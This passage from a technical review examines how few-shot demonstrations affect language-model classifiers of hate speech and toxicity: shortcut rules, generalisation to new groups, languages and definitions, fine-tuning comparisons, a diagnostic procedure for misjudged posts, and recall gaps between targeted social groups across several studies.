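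Some shortcuts arise by accident. If a feature such as an exclamation mark is unrelated to hate and appears in half of all posts, it has a one in eight chance of perfectly matching the labels of four demonstrations, in one direction or the other (2 × 1/2⁴). With 20 such features, two or three will match on average. With 16 demonstrations, the chance for each feature falls to 1 in 32,768, so longer prompts remove nearly all accidental shortcuts. They don't remove systematic ones, because each added post from the same news story repeats the pattern.

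### Toxicity or the group mentioned

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which rule GPT-3 follows when the demonstrations fit two rules equally well. It compared two versions of the model, the original davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations in which two features always agreed, with only 1 and 0 as labels. The features disagreed in all 1,200 test texts, so every answer followed one feature or the other.

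For toxicity, the team used online comments from the CivilComments dataset. In one set-up, the toxic comments in the prompt all mentioned Muslims and the harmless ones all mentioned Christians or Jews. Other set-ups paired toxicity with gender, sexuality, race, comment length or the use of capitals.

In reviews of films and restaurants, text-davinci-002 followed the reviewer's opinion 97.3% of the time and features such as length or punctuation 2.7%. With comments, it followed toxicity 45.9% of the time and the competing feature 54.1%. Si and colleagues interpret this as showing no strong preference. But it could also mean that the model had learned neither rule, since a program that always answered "1" would follow each feature half the time.

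They then tried to steer the model towards one feature or the other. These are the results for text-davinci-002 when toxicity competed with religion:

| Change to the prompt | Followed toxicity when that was the aim | Followed religion when that was the aim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Label words that name the feature | 49.5% | 92.3% |
| A written instruction | 56.5% | 90.6% |
| An explanation after each demonstration | 57.7% | 94.3% |
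| Half the demonstrations replaced with ones that separate the features | 56.8% | 78.2% |

Demonstrations easily got the model to sort comments by religion, but getting it to sort them by toxicity was hard. Even with eight demonstrations that contradicted the religion rule, its answers matched that rule 43.2% of the time. Two added demonstrations may logically determine which rule applies without getting the model to follow it.

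The difference may arise because a single word usually reveals a comment's religion, whereas toxicity takes judgement. Both models are now very old, and Si and colleagues caution against using their results to draw conclusions about biases towards protected groups. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it on a current model with a few dozen test sentences.

Shortcuts can also come from the choice of examples, as in Shejole and Bhattacharyya's hand-picked set, or from the model's training. *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, given few-shot prompts, misclassified tweets that contained phrases such as "down with" but did not meet the criteria for hate speech. This looks like a keyword shortcut, although the model could have learned it in training. Adding a harmless "down with" tweet to the demonstrations and running the prompt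 again would help show whether the shortcut came from the demonstrations or from training.

### A new target group or a new kind of harm

If the demonstrations concern Poles and Muslims, a post about disabled people is a new case. A clean test would compare the errors on posts about one group with and without that group in the demonstrations, keeping the number of demonstrations the same. Neither Si and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran that test, but Zhang and colleagues did something related with whole categories of harm.

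In one experiment, the demonstrations of a combined "harmful" category given to Llama-3.1-8B included spam and negative film reviews, along with harmless texts from the same two sources, but no toxic comments. With enough demonstrations, the model still blocked more than 98% of the toxic comments it was tested on. Adding one or two toxic examples helped a lot when the prompt was otherwise short, but hardly at all when it was long.

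Zhang and colleagues present this as generalisation from one kind of harm to another, but the model more likely relied on the ordinary meaning of "harmful", since nothing in a spam message shows that insults are harmful. The demonstrations probably mainly made its use of the label more stable. The success rate also appears to cover only toxic comments, so a prompt that made the model flag more comments, toxic or not, would score well too. Elsewhere in the study, prompts that mixed several kinds of harm produced many more false alarms than prompts about one kind.

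The reverse experiment is more informative because it goes against the model's prior. The imagined user didn't mind toxic comments, so the prompt included up to eight of them relabelled as benign. Without these examples, the model kept blocking toxic comments. One or two examples changed this when there were few other demonstrations, but they became less effective as the researchers added more spam and film reviews. Four or more worked reliably. When the prompt also explicitly redefined toxicity as benign, the model let through about 99% of toxic comments with eight relabelled examples among 128 others.

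Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other demonstrations reinforced the link between toxicity and harm, but those demonstrations contained no toxic comments. They may instead have reinforced a broad idea of harm that includes toxicity, or outnumbered the relabelled examples.

The two experiments suggest that a model judges uncovered cases by its prior. This helps a user with an ordinary standard, who doesn't need an example for every group, but not a user with an unusual one. The relabelling was also coarse, because the toxic comments came from a collection that includes threats and identity-based hate as well as swearing, and somebody who wants to allow swearing rarely wants to allow threats. The experiment did not test whether relabelling only the swearing would make the model allow threats too.

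### Implicit hostility, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

If all the hateful demonstrations contain crude insults, the rule "contains a crude insult" fits them as well as "expresses hostility to a group". The two rules give different answers for "Funny how bikes started disappearing when the new families moved in", which hints that the families are thieves but contains no insult or slur. A direct test would show a model only explicit examples of hate and then ask it to judge implicit ones, but the closest results come from experiments with other designs.

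In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) fine-tuned open models on 52,000 labelled posts with explanations, drawn from eight datasets, and tested them on datasets with different definitions. One test asked the models to sort implicit hate into six types, including irony, incitement and white grievance. No model did well without training on that dataset. Two Llama 2 models scored below 0.3 in macro-F1 even after fine-tuning on 256 examples of each type, although a smaller model reached 0.56. Sorting implicit hate into types is harder than detecting it, so the models could probably detect more than these scores indicate. Still, the results suggest that a few demonstrations of implicit hate may not be enough.

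Asking the untrained Llama models for an explanation before the label improved results on two of the test datasets but worsened them on the dataset built around implicit hate.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different problem, reworded posts. They took 100 harmful texts from each of their three datasets and used a program to alter between 10% and 50% of the words. With 196 ordinary demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B blocked about 97% of the lightly altered toxic comments and 93% of the heavily altered ones. Adding the original comment and one altered version to the prompt raised the rate above 99%. More versions didn't always help. With four altered versions of a spam message in the prompt, the rate on the most heavily altered spam fell below 90%.

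Random changes to the wording leave most of an insult's vocabulary in place, whereas a person trying to get past a filter can replace the insult with a hint. The team also didn't report how the extra examples affected the model's judgements of harmless texts that resembled the blocked one. For example, adding a hateful joke about a group to the prompt might make the model block every joke about that group.

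Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs create the opposite risk. If the only demonstration containing "queer" is an insult, the model could label every sentence containing the word as hateful, including "My queer book club meets on Fridays". One harmless use in the prompt would contradict that rule. The available results don't show how often models make this mistake after seeing only hostile uses. Chochlakis and colleagues drew the demonstrations and test items for their reclaimed-slur test from the same collection of slur sentences, and Bateni retrieved demonstrations from HateCheck, which was also the test set. The demonstrations in both studies therefore covered the kind of case being tested.

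### Another language

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts in eight languages. They tried many prompt styles, such as step-by-step reasoning, playing a moderator, or translating the post first, and combined several of these with one to five demonstrations. The table gives macro-F1, in per cent, for the best prompt of each kind on real posts:

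| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot | Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.1 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| Portuguese | 70.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
| Hindi | 52.1 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| Arabic | 62.7 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 65.9 |
| French | 55.2 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| Italian | 75.9 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| German | 50.2 | 78.1 | 50.2 | 77.6 |
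| Turkish | 76.2 | 81.8 | 75.9 | 77.0 |

In German, Llama and Qwen both scored more than 27 points higher with few-shot prompts. The German dataset is adversarial, meaning that people wrote its texts to mislead classifiers. Across the other seven languages, Llama gained an average of 2.7 points and Qwen lost 0.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because most of the best few-shot prompts also used another technique, and each score is the best of many on the test data.

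The demonstrations came from the same dataset as the test posts, so these results don't show whether English examples could convey a standard for Hindi posts. Ghorbanpour and colleagues also tested the models on versions of HateCheck in seven of the languages. HateCheck has no training set, so the demonstrations there presumably came from the real posts too. If so, the models were tested on new kinds of cases, since real posts rarely resemble HateCheck's template sentences. The best few-shot prompt beat the best zero-shot one in 13 of 14 comparisons, by just under 3 points on average.

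Small models fine-tuned on the real posts did much worse under this change. On those posts, at least one of the two fine-tuned models beat the best prompt in five of the eight languages. On HateCheck in French, Arabic and Hindi, the fine-tuned models scored 23% to 27%. About 70% of HateCheck's texts are hateful, and a program that labelled everything "not hateful" would score about 23%. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned a standard so specific to their training posts that they flagged almost nothing else. A prompted language model keeps its broad prior, which limits how far it can be steered but also prevents this kind of failure.

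Studies disagree about how much few-shot demonstrations help in individual languages. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.670 to 0.857 on Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a study that includes Bengali, Llama 2 7B was hardly better with 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations than with none. Adding definitions of hateful and non-hateful speech raised its F1 by about 7% on average. In an early multilingual study, *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), models made little use of four demonstrations in English, Italian, Portuguese, Polish or Spanish. Language may not explain the disagreement, because differences in the models, the datasets and the handling of refusals could all contribute.

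### Another dataset's definition

A user with few labelled examples may want to borrow some that others labelled under a different definition. Kocielnik, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Label Less by Using Out-of-Domain Data?*, tried to make this work by pairing each demonstration with the question its annotators had answered. A borrowed post might appear with "Does this post contain offense to a group?" and the new post with "Does this post contain rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language?" In principle, the model could then infer how the two standards relate.

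The new posts were tweets about #MeToo, and the borrowed ones came from two other datasets with six kinds of label between them. A program chose 32 demonstrations for each tweet by similarity of wording, half of them positive. These are the AUC scores for Megatron, a model with 22 billion parameters, when 100 tweets with the right kind of label were also available:

| Borrowed labels | Sexually explicit tweets | Toxic tweets |
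|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| Sexual content | 61.9 | 57.7 |
| Offence to a group | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| Intentional insults | 61.3 | 57.5 |
| Offensive language | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| Hateful, offensive or profane content | 70.3 | 57.4 |
| Insults or threats | 64.5 | 57.3 |

Every borrowed set helped with sexually explicit tweets and hurt with toxic ones. Examples labelled for sexual content were the second least useful for finding sexually explicit tweets, though they should have been among the most useful if the model had related the two definitions. Across all the experiments, the correlation between label similarity and improvement was weakly negative (−0.27). The borrowed examples may have helped mainly by showing the model more social media posts with answers, which would be elicitation rather than a transfer of standards.

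Kocielnik and colleagues found that borrowing helped most where the model started out worst, with a correlation of −0.66. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, as with the annotators in Chochlakis and colleagues' study. The labels treated as correct came from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, so the experiment measured agreement with another program rather than with people. All the scores are low, given that an AUC of 50 is chance.

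A change of platform can matter as much as a change of definition. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B with 48 demonstrations from public datasets reached an F1 of 0.887 on test texts from those datasets and 0.795 on posts from the social network Mastodon. The true drop is probably larger because of how the team selected the Mastodon posts. They ran the same model on 15,000 posts, then kept 1,500 of the 2,384 it flagged and 1,500 of the 12,616 it did not. Each unflagged post they kept therefore represents about eight in the original sample, while each flagged post represents fewer than two. The model's recall on the selected posts was 88%, but if it flagged mostly the same posts when tested on them as it had the first time, its recall on the original sample would be about 60%.

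F1 unexpectedly fell to 0.770 when labelled Mastodon posts replaced the public demonstrations. It rose to 0.875 when another model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied a reason for each demonstration's label, and the share of harmless posts flagged fell from 22% to 2%. In this version Llama also wrote a reason before each verdict, so the gain may come from that step rather than from the reasons in the demonstrations. Most of the "harmful" posts were merely negative, such as people venting about their own lives. When the model had to name the kind of harm, its F1 for toxic posts was 0.509 with public demonstrations, 0.449 with Mastodon ones and 0.563 with reasons added.

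### Training on other datasets: HIPPO

Fine-tuning on many datasets is another way to prepare a model for new cases. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related abuse, about 650,000 texts, and fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B on them. They call the result HIPPO. To test it on unfamiliar data, they also trained nine versions that each left out one test dataset. These are some of the macro-F1 scores, in per cent:

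| Test | Zero-shot, before training | Trained without this dataset | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Sexism (EDOS) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
| Offensive language (OffensEval) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Hateful or offensive content (HASOC) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| Hate against women or immigrants (HatEval) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| Whether an insult has a target (HASOC) | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
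| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

The score on misogyny rose from 59.8 to 78.4, but that version of the model had still been trained on the EDOS texts on sexism and the HatEval tweets about women. The result therefore shows that one dataset's standard for misogyny can carry over to another's, but not that the model could judge an unfamiliar target group.

On 6 of the 17 tasks, training on the other datasets lowered the score. In three of the six, the model had to decide whether an insult has a target. Edman and colleagues point out that the share of targeted texts in the training data differs sharply between those datasets, from 51% in one to 85% or 88% in the others. A model trained on one could therefore predict "targeted" too often or too rarely on another, much as majority label bias skews predictions from a few-shot prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because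 on the HASOC version of this task even the model trained on HASOC did worse than the untrained one.

Edman and colleagues report no few-shot scores because, they write, they could not find a few-shot prompt that even matched zero-shot prompting. This is a useful warning that demonstrations can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. The team doesn't describe which examples they tried, how many, or in what order, and the model had only 4 billion parameters. They also cleaned up the zero-shot answers, for instance by accepting "Yes." for "yes", which left fewer format errors for demonstrations to correct.

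*From BERT to Qwen* (2025), by contrast, found that few-shot prompts did substantially better than zero-shot ones with small Qwen and Gemma models, and Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco's results mostly agree. Two papers that share two authors also describe the same earlier study differently. Edman and colleagues cite it as showing that few-shot prompts did worse than zero-shot ones, while Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite it as showing that few-shot prompts help.

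HIPPO also doesn't show that fine-tuning handles a new case better than demonstrations do. The leave-one-out versions learned from hundreds of thousands of labels and were compared with a zero-shot prompt that contained no definition and that the team describes as unoptimised. A user with 20 examples and an unusual standard can't repeat that training. They could put their examples into a prompt for HIPPO, but the paper doesn't test whether the training made the model easier or harder to steer.

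HIPPO's training data was entirely English, so its results in other languages provide a test on languages left out of training. In these languages, the fully trained model generally did worse than the untrained one on classification and on HateCheck. It was weakest in Arabic and Hindi, and poor at recognising slurs, which differ from language to language. It was almost perfect on harmless texts, which Edman and colleagues attribute to the model's familiarity with such text from its original training. It could also have flagged too little in these languages, as Ghorbanpour and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset held up better, so a small amount of English training may transfer to other languages even when a large amount does not.

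### Telling three kinds of failure apart

When a model gets an uncovered case wrong, there are three possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

- The model inferred the wrong rule. It flags the Muslim neighbours' street party because every earlier mention of Muslims came with the label "hateful".
- The model inferred the right rule but did not apply it. It would flag an insult to refugees, but it doesn't know that "Goldstücke" is one.
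- The user's standard was undecided. The user has never settled whether "Poles are always late" is hateful, so there is no right answer for the model to find.

A single wrong verdict looks the same in all three cases. The following test distinguishes them. It starts with the user's own labels, because the model's mistakes are only meaningful if those labels are stable.

1. Mix the misjudged posts with others and label them all again, without looking at the old labels or the model's verdicts. If several people are supposed to share the standard, each should do this alone. Posts that get different labels are undecided.
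2. For the remaining posts, list the shortcuts that the demonstrations allow and write ten obvious test sentences for each missing kind of post. In the opening example, that means ten harmless sentences about Muslims and ten blatant insults to other groups. If the model fails these, it is probably following the wrong rule.
3. If it passes, return to the misjudged post and add the fact that the model may have missed, such as "In this forum, 'Goldstücke' is a derogatory term for refugees." The note should not mention the label. If the verdict changes, the model had the right rule but had not recognised that the post fell under it.

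Ten sentences of each kind are enough for a rough answer. A model that guessed at random would get nine or more out of ten right only about 1% of the time. The model being tested has to pass both sets, because a model that answered "not hateful" to everything would get all the harmless sentences right.

If the model fails step 2, the user can add the two missing kinds of post to the prompt, or state the rule in words, and run the test sentences again. If it still fails, the rule is no longer ambiguous, so the more likely cause is a strong prior, as with the relabelled toxic comments that needed four or more examples. If the note in step 3 makes no difference, the test sentences may have been too easy, and testing a few that are closer to the misjudged post may reveal a narrower shortcut.

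Si and colleagues' figures show why the steps are necessary. Without any help, text-davinci-002 followed toxicity on 42.0% of the comments where toxicity and religion called for different labels, as if it were using the wrong rule. An instruction stating the right rule raised that share only to 56.5%, but the same kind of instruction made the model follow religion 90.6% of the time. The model could evidently follow an instruction, so the ambiguous prompt was only part of the problem. Either the model could not recognise toxicity in these comments or the annotators' labels were debatable, and only relabelling the comments could show which.

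If the user hasn't decided how a post should be labelled, they need to do that before trying to improve the prompt. They can then add the post and its label to the prompt as a demonstration. If they can't decide, any label in the prompt would be arbitrary, and it makes more sense to send posts of that kind to a person.

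## Effects on errors across social groups

Demonstrations can raise a classifier's average score while making it worse at recognising hatred of one particular group. Suppose a user tests two prompts on 1,000 posts. Half are about Muslims and half about women, and each half contains 100 hateful posts. The counts are invented:

| | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts about Muslims caught, of 100 | 70 | 85 |
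| Hateful posts about women caught, of 100 | 66 | 60 |
| Harmless posts about Muslims flagged, of 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless posts about women flagged, of 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Accuracy over all posts | 77.6% | 86.5% |

Accuracy rises by almost nine points and macro-F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but the classifier misses six more hateful posts about women than before. The recall gap, which is the difference between the two groups' recall, grows from 70 − 66 = 4 points without demonstrations to 85 − 60 = 25 points with them. With more than two groups, researchers often report the largest difference between any two.

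The gap in recall alone doesn't show whether each group's recall rose or fell. It would also have widened if recall had risen for Muslims and stayed the same for women, and it can narrow because recall falls for the group where it was higher. The gap doesn't measure false alarms, which matter because flagging harmless posts about a group can silence its members. A user therefore needs recall and the false alarm rate for each group.

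### Ten demonstrations, twelve models and three datasets

Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, ran one of the first studies of how demonstrations affect such gaps. They used twelve models available in 2023 and three tasks:

- guessing a person's occupation from a biography, comparing men with women;
- judging whether a tweet is happy or sad, comparing African-American with Standard American English;
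- judging whether a post is toxic, using the HateXplain dataset and comparing posts by the race of the people they target.

Of the datasets Aguirre and colleagues used, only HateXplain involves a social judgement. They put ten demonstrations in each few-shot prompt, chosen at random, for similarity to the test text, for variety, from the same group as the test text, or from a balanced mix of groups. Their fairness score is 100 minus the largest gap in recall between groups, in percentage points.

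Adding random demonstrations improved performance about 70% of the time and made fairness worse about 60% of the time. On HateXplain, the macro-F1 of OpenAI's davinci-003 rose from 64.1 to 70.0, but its fairness score fell from 84.7 to 74.0 because its recall gap grew from 15.3 to 26.0 points.

Four of the twelve models beat random guessing on HateXplain with every kind of prompt. These are their recall gaps in points, with the averages for the four:

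| Demonstrations | davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo | Flan-UL2 | Llama-2-13B-chat | Mean gap | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 14.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 62.4 |
| Random | 26.0 | 19.5 | 16.2 | 28.9 | 22.7 | 66.9 |
| Similar | 22.0 | 26.2 | 14.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 | 66.9 |
| Varied | 30.4 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 65.4 |
| Same group | 17.4 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 6.7 | 14.9 | 65.2 |
| Balanced groups | 20.5 | 21.4 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 66.9 |

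Demonstrations widened the gap for three of the models and narrowed it for Flan-UL2.

Aguirre and colleagues found that using examples from the same group, which they had expected to help, was the least successful method for both performance and fairness across all models and tasks. The four models in the table are a partial exception, because three of them had a smaller gap with same-group examples than with any other kind. Those three had a slightly smaller gap still with no demonstrations, so the method's benefit was mostly that it widened the gap less than other examples did. It also requires the user to know which group a post targets before the model has judged it.

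Naming the target's race in every demonstration and in the test post had a more consistent effect on Flan-UL2, narrowing the gap on HateXplain with all six kinds of prompt but also lowering F1 each time. With ten random demonstrations, the gap fell from 16.2 to 11.2 points and F1 from 68.4 to 65.9.

The paper gives one score for each combination of model and prompt. A different set of ten examples might change a gap by several points, so small differences in the table mean little.

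### Why poor classifiers can look fair

A program can have little or no recall gap between groups and still be useless. For example, one that flips a coin catches about half of the hateful posts about every group, and one that flags everything catches all of them.

UL2, an older open model, apparently stopped distinguishing between posts on HateXplain when given varied or same-group demonstrations. It had a perfect fairness score of 100 but a macro-F1 of 44.4, just below the 45.2 of random guessing. Both F1 figures fit a test set in which about 80% of the posts are toxic, where a program that always answered "toxic" would score 44.4. On the occupation task, Llama-2-13B without demonstrations also scored 100 for fairness, but it was wrong about nearly everyone, with an F1 of 2.1.

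Aguirre and colleagues disregarded the fairness scores of models that did worse than guessing, but models that do only slightly better than guessing can also score high on fairness while performing poorly. Among the remaining models, the highest fairness score on HateXplain was 99.1, from Llama-2-70B-chat with no demonstrations, which had an F1 of only 48.5.

A model can have similar recall across groups and still perform well. BERTweet, a small model fine-tuned on HateXplain, had an F1 of 72.7 and a recall gap of 60 points. When the researchers added a penalty for unequal recall to its training, the gap fell to 13 points and F1 rose slightly, to 73.2. Users who only write prompts have no equivalent way to penalize unequal recall.

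### Demonstrations balanced by group

The obvious remedy is to give every group the same number of hateful and harmless examples. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used such prompts for online comments, with one toxic and one harmless example for each group. To compare comments about women and men, for instance, a prompt held four demonstrations. These are the results for those two groups on the Civil Comments dataset:

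| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, balanced | Recall gap, zero-shot | Recall gap, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 74.6% | 79.8% | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.8% | 80.7% | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 77.3% | 0.8 | 7.6 |

All the models became more accurate, but every recall gap widened. The study also compared two races and three religions, and repeated the comparisons on a second dataset. The balanced demonstrations raised accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons overall, widened the recall gap in 13, and narrowed the gap in false alarms in 12, including all six comparisons of religions.

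A likely reason is that the models flagged too much without demonstrations. A model that flags most comments misses few toxic ones about any group, so its recall can't differ much between groups. If the demonstrations made the models flag fewer comments, false alarms would become rarer and more even across groups, but the new misses could affect one group more than another. That trade-off might be acceptable to a user who mainly wants to avoid wrongful removals, but not to one who wants to protect people from abuse.

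Wang and colleagues also swapped the group named in a comment and measured how much the model's probability changed. With demonstrations, Llama became less sensitive to the swap in all six comparisons, while the two Qwen models became more sensitive in all twelve of theirs. A one-sentence instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced sensitivity in all 18 comparisons, but the recall gap between women and men on Civil Comments was still wider with that instruction than it was zero-shot in all three models.

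The study used only balanced few-shot prompts, so it shows that balance doesn't guarantee equal recall, but not whether balanced examples work better than random ones. Aguirre and colleagues compared the two. The balanced mix had a smaller gap than random examples for two of the four models in the HateXplain table and a larger gap for the other two.

Results from medical imaging are more encouraging. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) reports that demographically balanced demonstrations similar to the test case consistently reduced gaps by gender, race and ethnicity. *BiasICL* (2025), which also studies models that read images, suggests that sensitivity to the demonstrations depends on how accurately a model can identify the groups. Groups are easy to identify in posts that name their target, but not in posts that only hint at it. Both studies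 group patients by their own characteristics, so the findings may not carry over to insults.

A better test for hate speech would vary the share of demonstrations about a group separately from the share with each label. Otherwise, a prompt with more demonstrations about women might also have more hateful ones, and the model's bias towards the majority label could explain any change. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a study of software fairness, defines the two shares separately and compares three mixes of them.

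### Stereotypes in the demonstrations

Demonstrations can themselves repeat or contradict a stereotype. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Bias after Prompting* with WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to say who the pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late", the pronoun could refer to either person. In "The nurse met the carpenter and thanked him", it can only refer to the carpenter.

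For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. A positive difference means the model associates the job with men. With no demonstrations, the differences for Llama 3 8B averaged 27.8 points, ignoring their direction.

They then gave the model 20 to 100 demonstrations. The average was 30.6 points with 100 demonstrations that followed the stereotypes and 20.6 with 100 that contradicted them. It fell furthest, to 15.1, when the contradicting demonstrations also featured the model's most biased occupations more often. But in every version, the new biases had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the model's original biases, which were measured without any task prompt.

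Both results can hold because a correlation ignores scale. If the biases for four occupations are +60, +20, −20 and −60 points and the demonstrations halve all of them, the average size of the bias falls from 40 to 20, but the correlation between old and new is 1. The model still associates the same jobs with the same gender, but less strongly. However, where the grammar allowed only one answer, the reweighted examples often reversed a bias, even for carpenters.

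Written statements changed the pattern more. When Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a claim that most drummers are women, Llama 3 8B's average bias fell to 9.3 points and the correlation became negative (−0.47). Replacing "most" with "all" reversed the pattern in three of the four models tested, but Falcon 40B still had a correlation of 0.87.

Working out who "she" refers to doesn't require judging whether a text is hateful, so these results don't show that hate speech classifiers keep their biases in the same way. But they do suggest that demonstrations might shrink a recall gap while the same groups still have the lowest recall. Ranking the groups by recall before and after adding demonstrations would check for this.

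### Prompting and fine-tuning across nine kinds of target

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, combined twelve English datasets of hate speech, stereotypes and assumptions about gender and jobs, 46,781 texts in all. Models had to say whether a text was biased and which of nine characteristics it targeted, such as gender, religion, nationality or physical appearance. The prompt contained a written policy and either no examples or five or ten retrieved ones. F1 in the table covers only the decision between biased and unbiased. The gap is the largest difference, in points, between the rates at which a model missed any two of the nine characteristics, so it is a recall gap across all nine:

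| Model | F1, no examples | F1, ten examples | Gap, no examples | Gap, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 68.9 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7 | 87.5 | 60.5 | 30.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.7 | 87.0 | 60.3 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.4 | 88.8 | 43.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 82.2 | 87.4 | 36.9 | 19.9 |

Examples narrowed the gap in errors between social groups for all four general-purpose models. For Llama Guard, a model built to moderate chatbots, the examples raised F1 but widened an already large gap by half.

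The F1 scores make the prompted models look better than they are at telling biased texts from unbiased ones. About 70% of the texts were biased, so a program that labelled every text as biased would score about 82, close to the general-purpose models' results without examples. Even with ten examples, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 56% of the unbiased texts as biased. The best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa-v2-XL, flagged 23% of them and reached an F1 of 93.8.

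Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leads to much smaller disparities. For missed bias, that was true only when they gave rarer targets more weight in training. The gap for the small model RoBERTa-base was 18.5 points with this weighting and 49.0 points without it, and the unweighted gap was larger than that of any of the four general-purpose models given ten examples.

Texts about nationality and physical appearance remained the hardest whatever the method. Some of these errors may be disagreements about categories, because the benchmark puts hostility to Chinese people under nationality but hostility to Asians under race. A model that recognised the hostility but chose the other category would be counted as missing it. The results don't show which nationalities had the most errors.

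Texts that attack two characteristics at once were also a weak point, and examples sometimes worked better than fine-tuning on them. Without examples, Llama-3.1-70B's miss rate on texts targeting both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 74 points from its rate on texts targeting only one. Ten examples reduced the difference to 16 points. The difference for the fine-tuned DeBERTa-v2-XL was 28 points, even with the weighting.

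### The same sentence about different groups

A raw gap in recall between groups can be misleading if the hateful posts about one group are subtler than those about another. Wang and Song (2026) avoided this problem in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* by using 421 HateCheck templates in which only the group changes. In September 2026, they tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash without demonstrations. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful texts and accuracy on harmless texts) above 95%.

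Two of the models, Hy4 and DeepSeek, nevertheless missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points respectively. Hy4 explained that "I really can't stand women like you" expressed personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It made this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hatred of women. Hy4's explanations may not reflect how it reached its verdicts, but they would still mislead a moderator who read them.

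Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the two gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 began to miss more hatred of them, sometimes citing the omission. A written list can therefore make a model miss more hatred of groups it leaves out.

Many of the apparent gaps between groups in false-alarm rates arose because HateCheck's test sentences differ by group. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences matched across groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points.

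Nobody appears to have repeated this test with demonstrations. A user could run the same sentences through three prompts: one with no examples, one with random examples, and one with examples balanced by group and label. None of the examples should come from the test templates. Using matched sentences across groups also makes small gaps easier to detect. With separate sets of 100 hateful posts per group and recall of around 75%, a gap of up to about 12 points could easily be due to chance.
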